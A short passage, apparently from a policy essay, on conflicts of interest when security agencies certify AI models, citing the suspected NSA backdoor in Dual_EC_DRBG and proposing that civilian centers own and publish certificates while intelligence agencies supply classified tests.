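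Customers may also distrust a certificate from a security agency. The Canadian Centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to the NSA, and such agencies have an interest in finding weaknesses they can use. Buyers of encryption have reason to worry about this, because the NSA is suspected of putting a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The same conflict exists with AI, because an agency that tests a model's hacking ability may also want to use that ability.

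The existing US center, which is part of the Commerce Department, and its British counterpart, which is part of a civilian science ministry, could partly solve this problem. They could own the certificate and publish the results, while the intelligence agencies supplied the classified tests. Foreign buyers would still have to trust tests they couldn't read, so the certificate should list those separately from the public ones.
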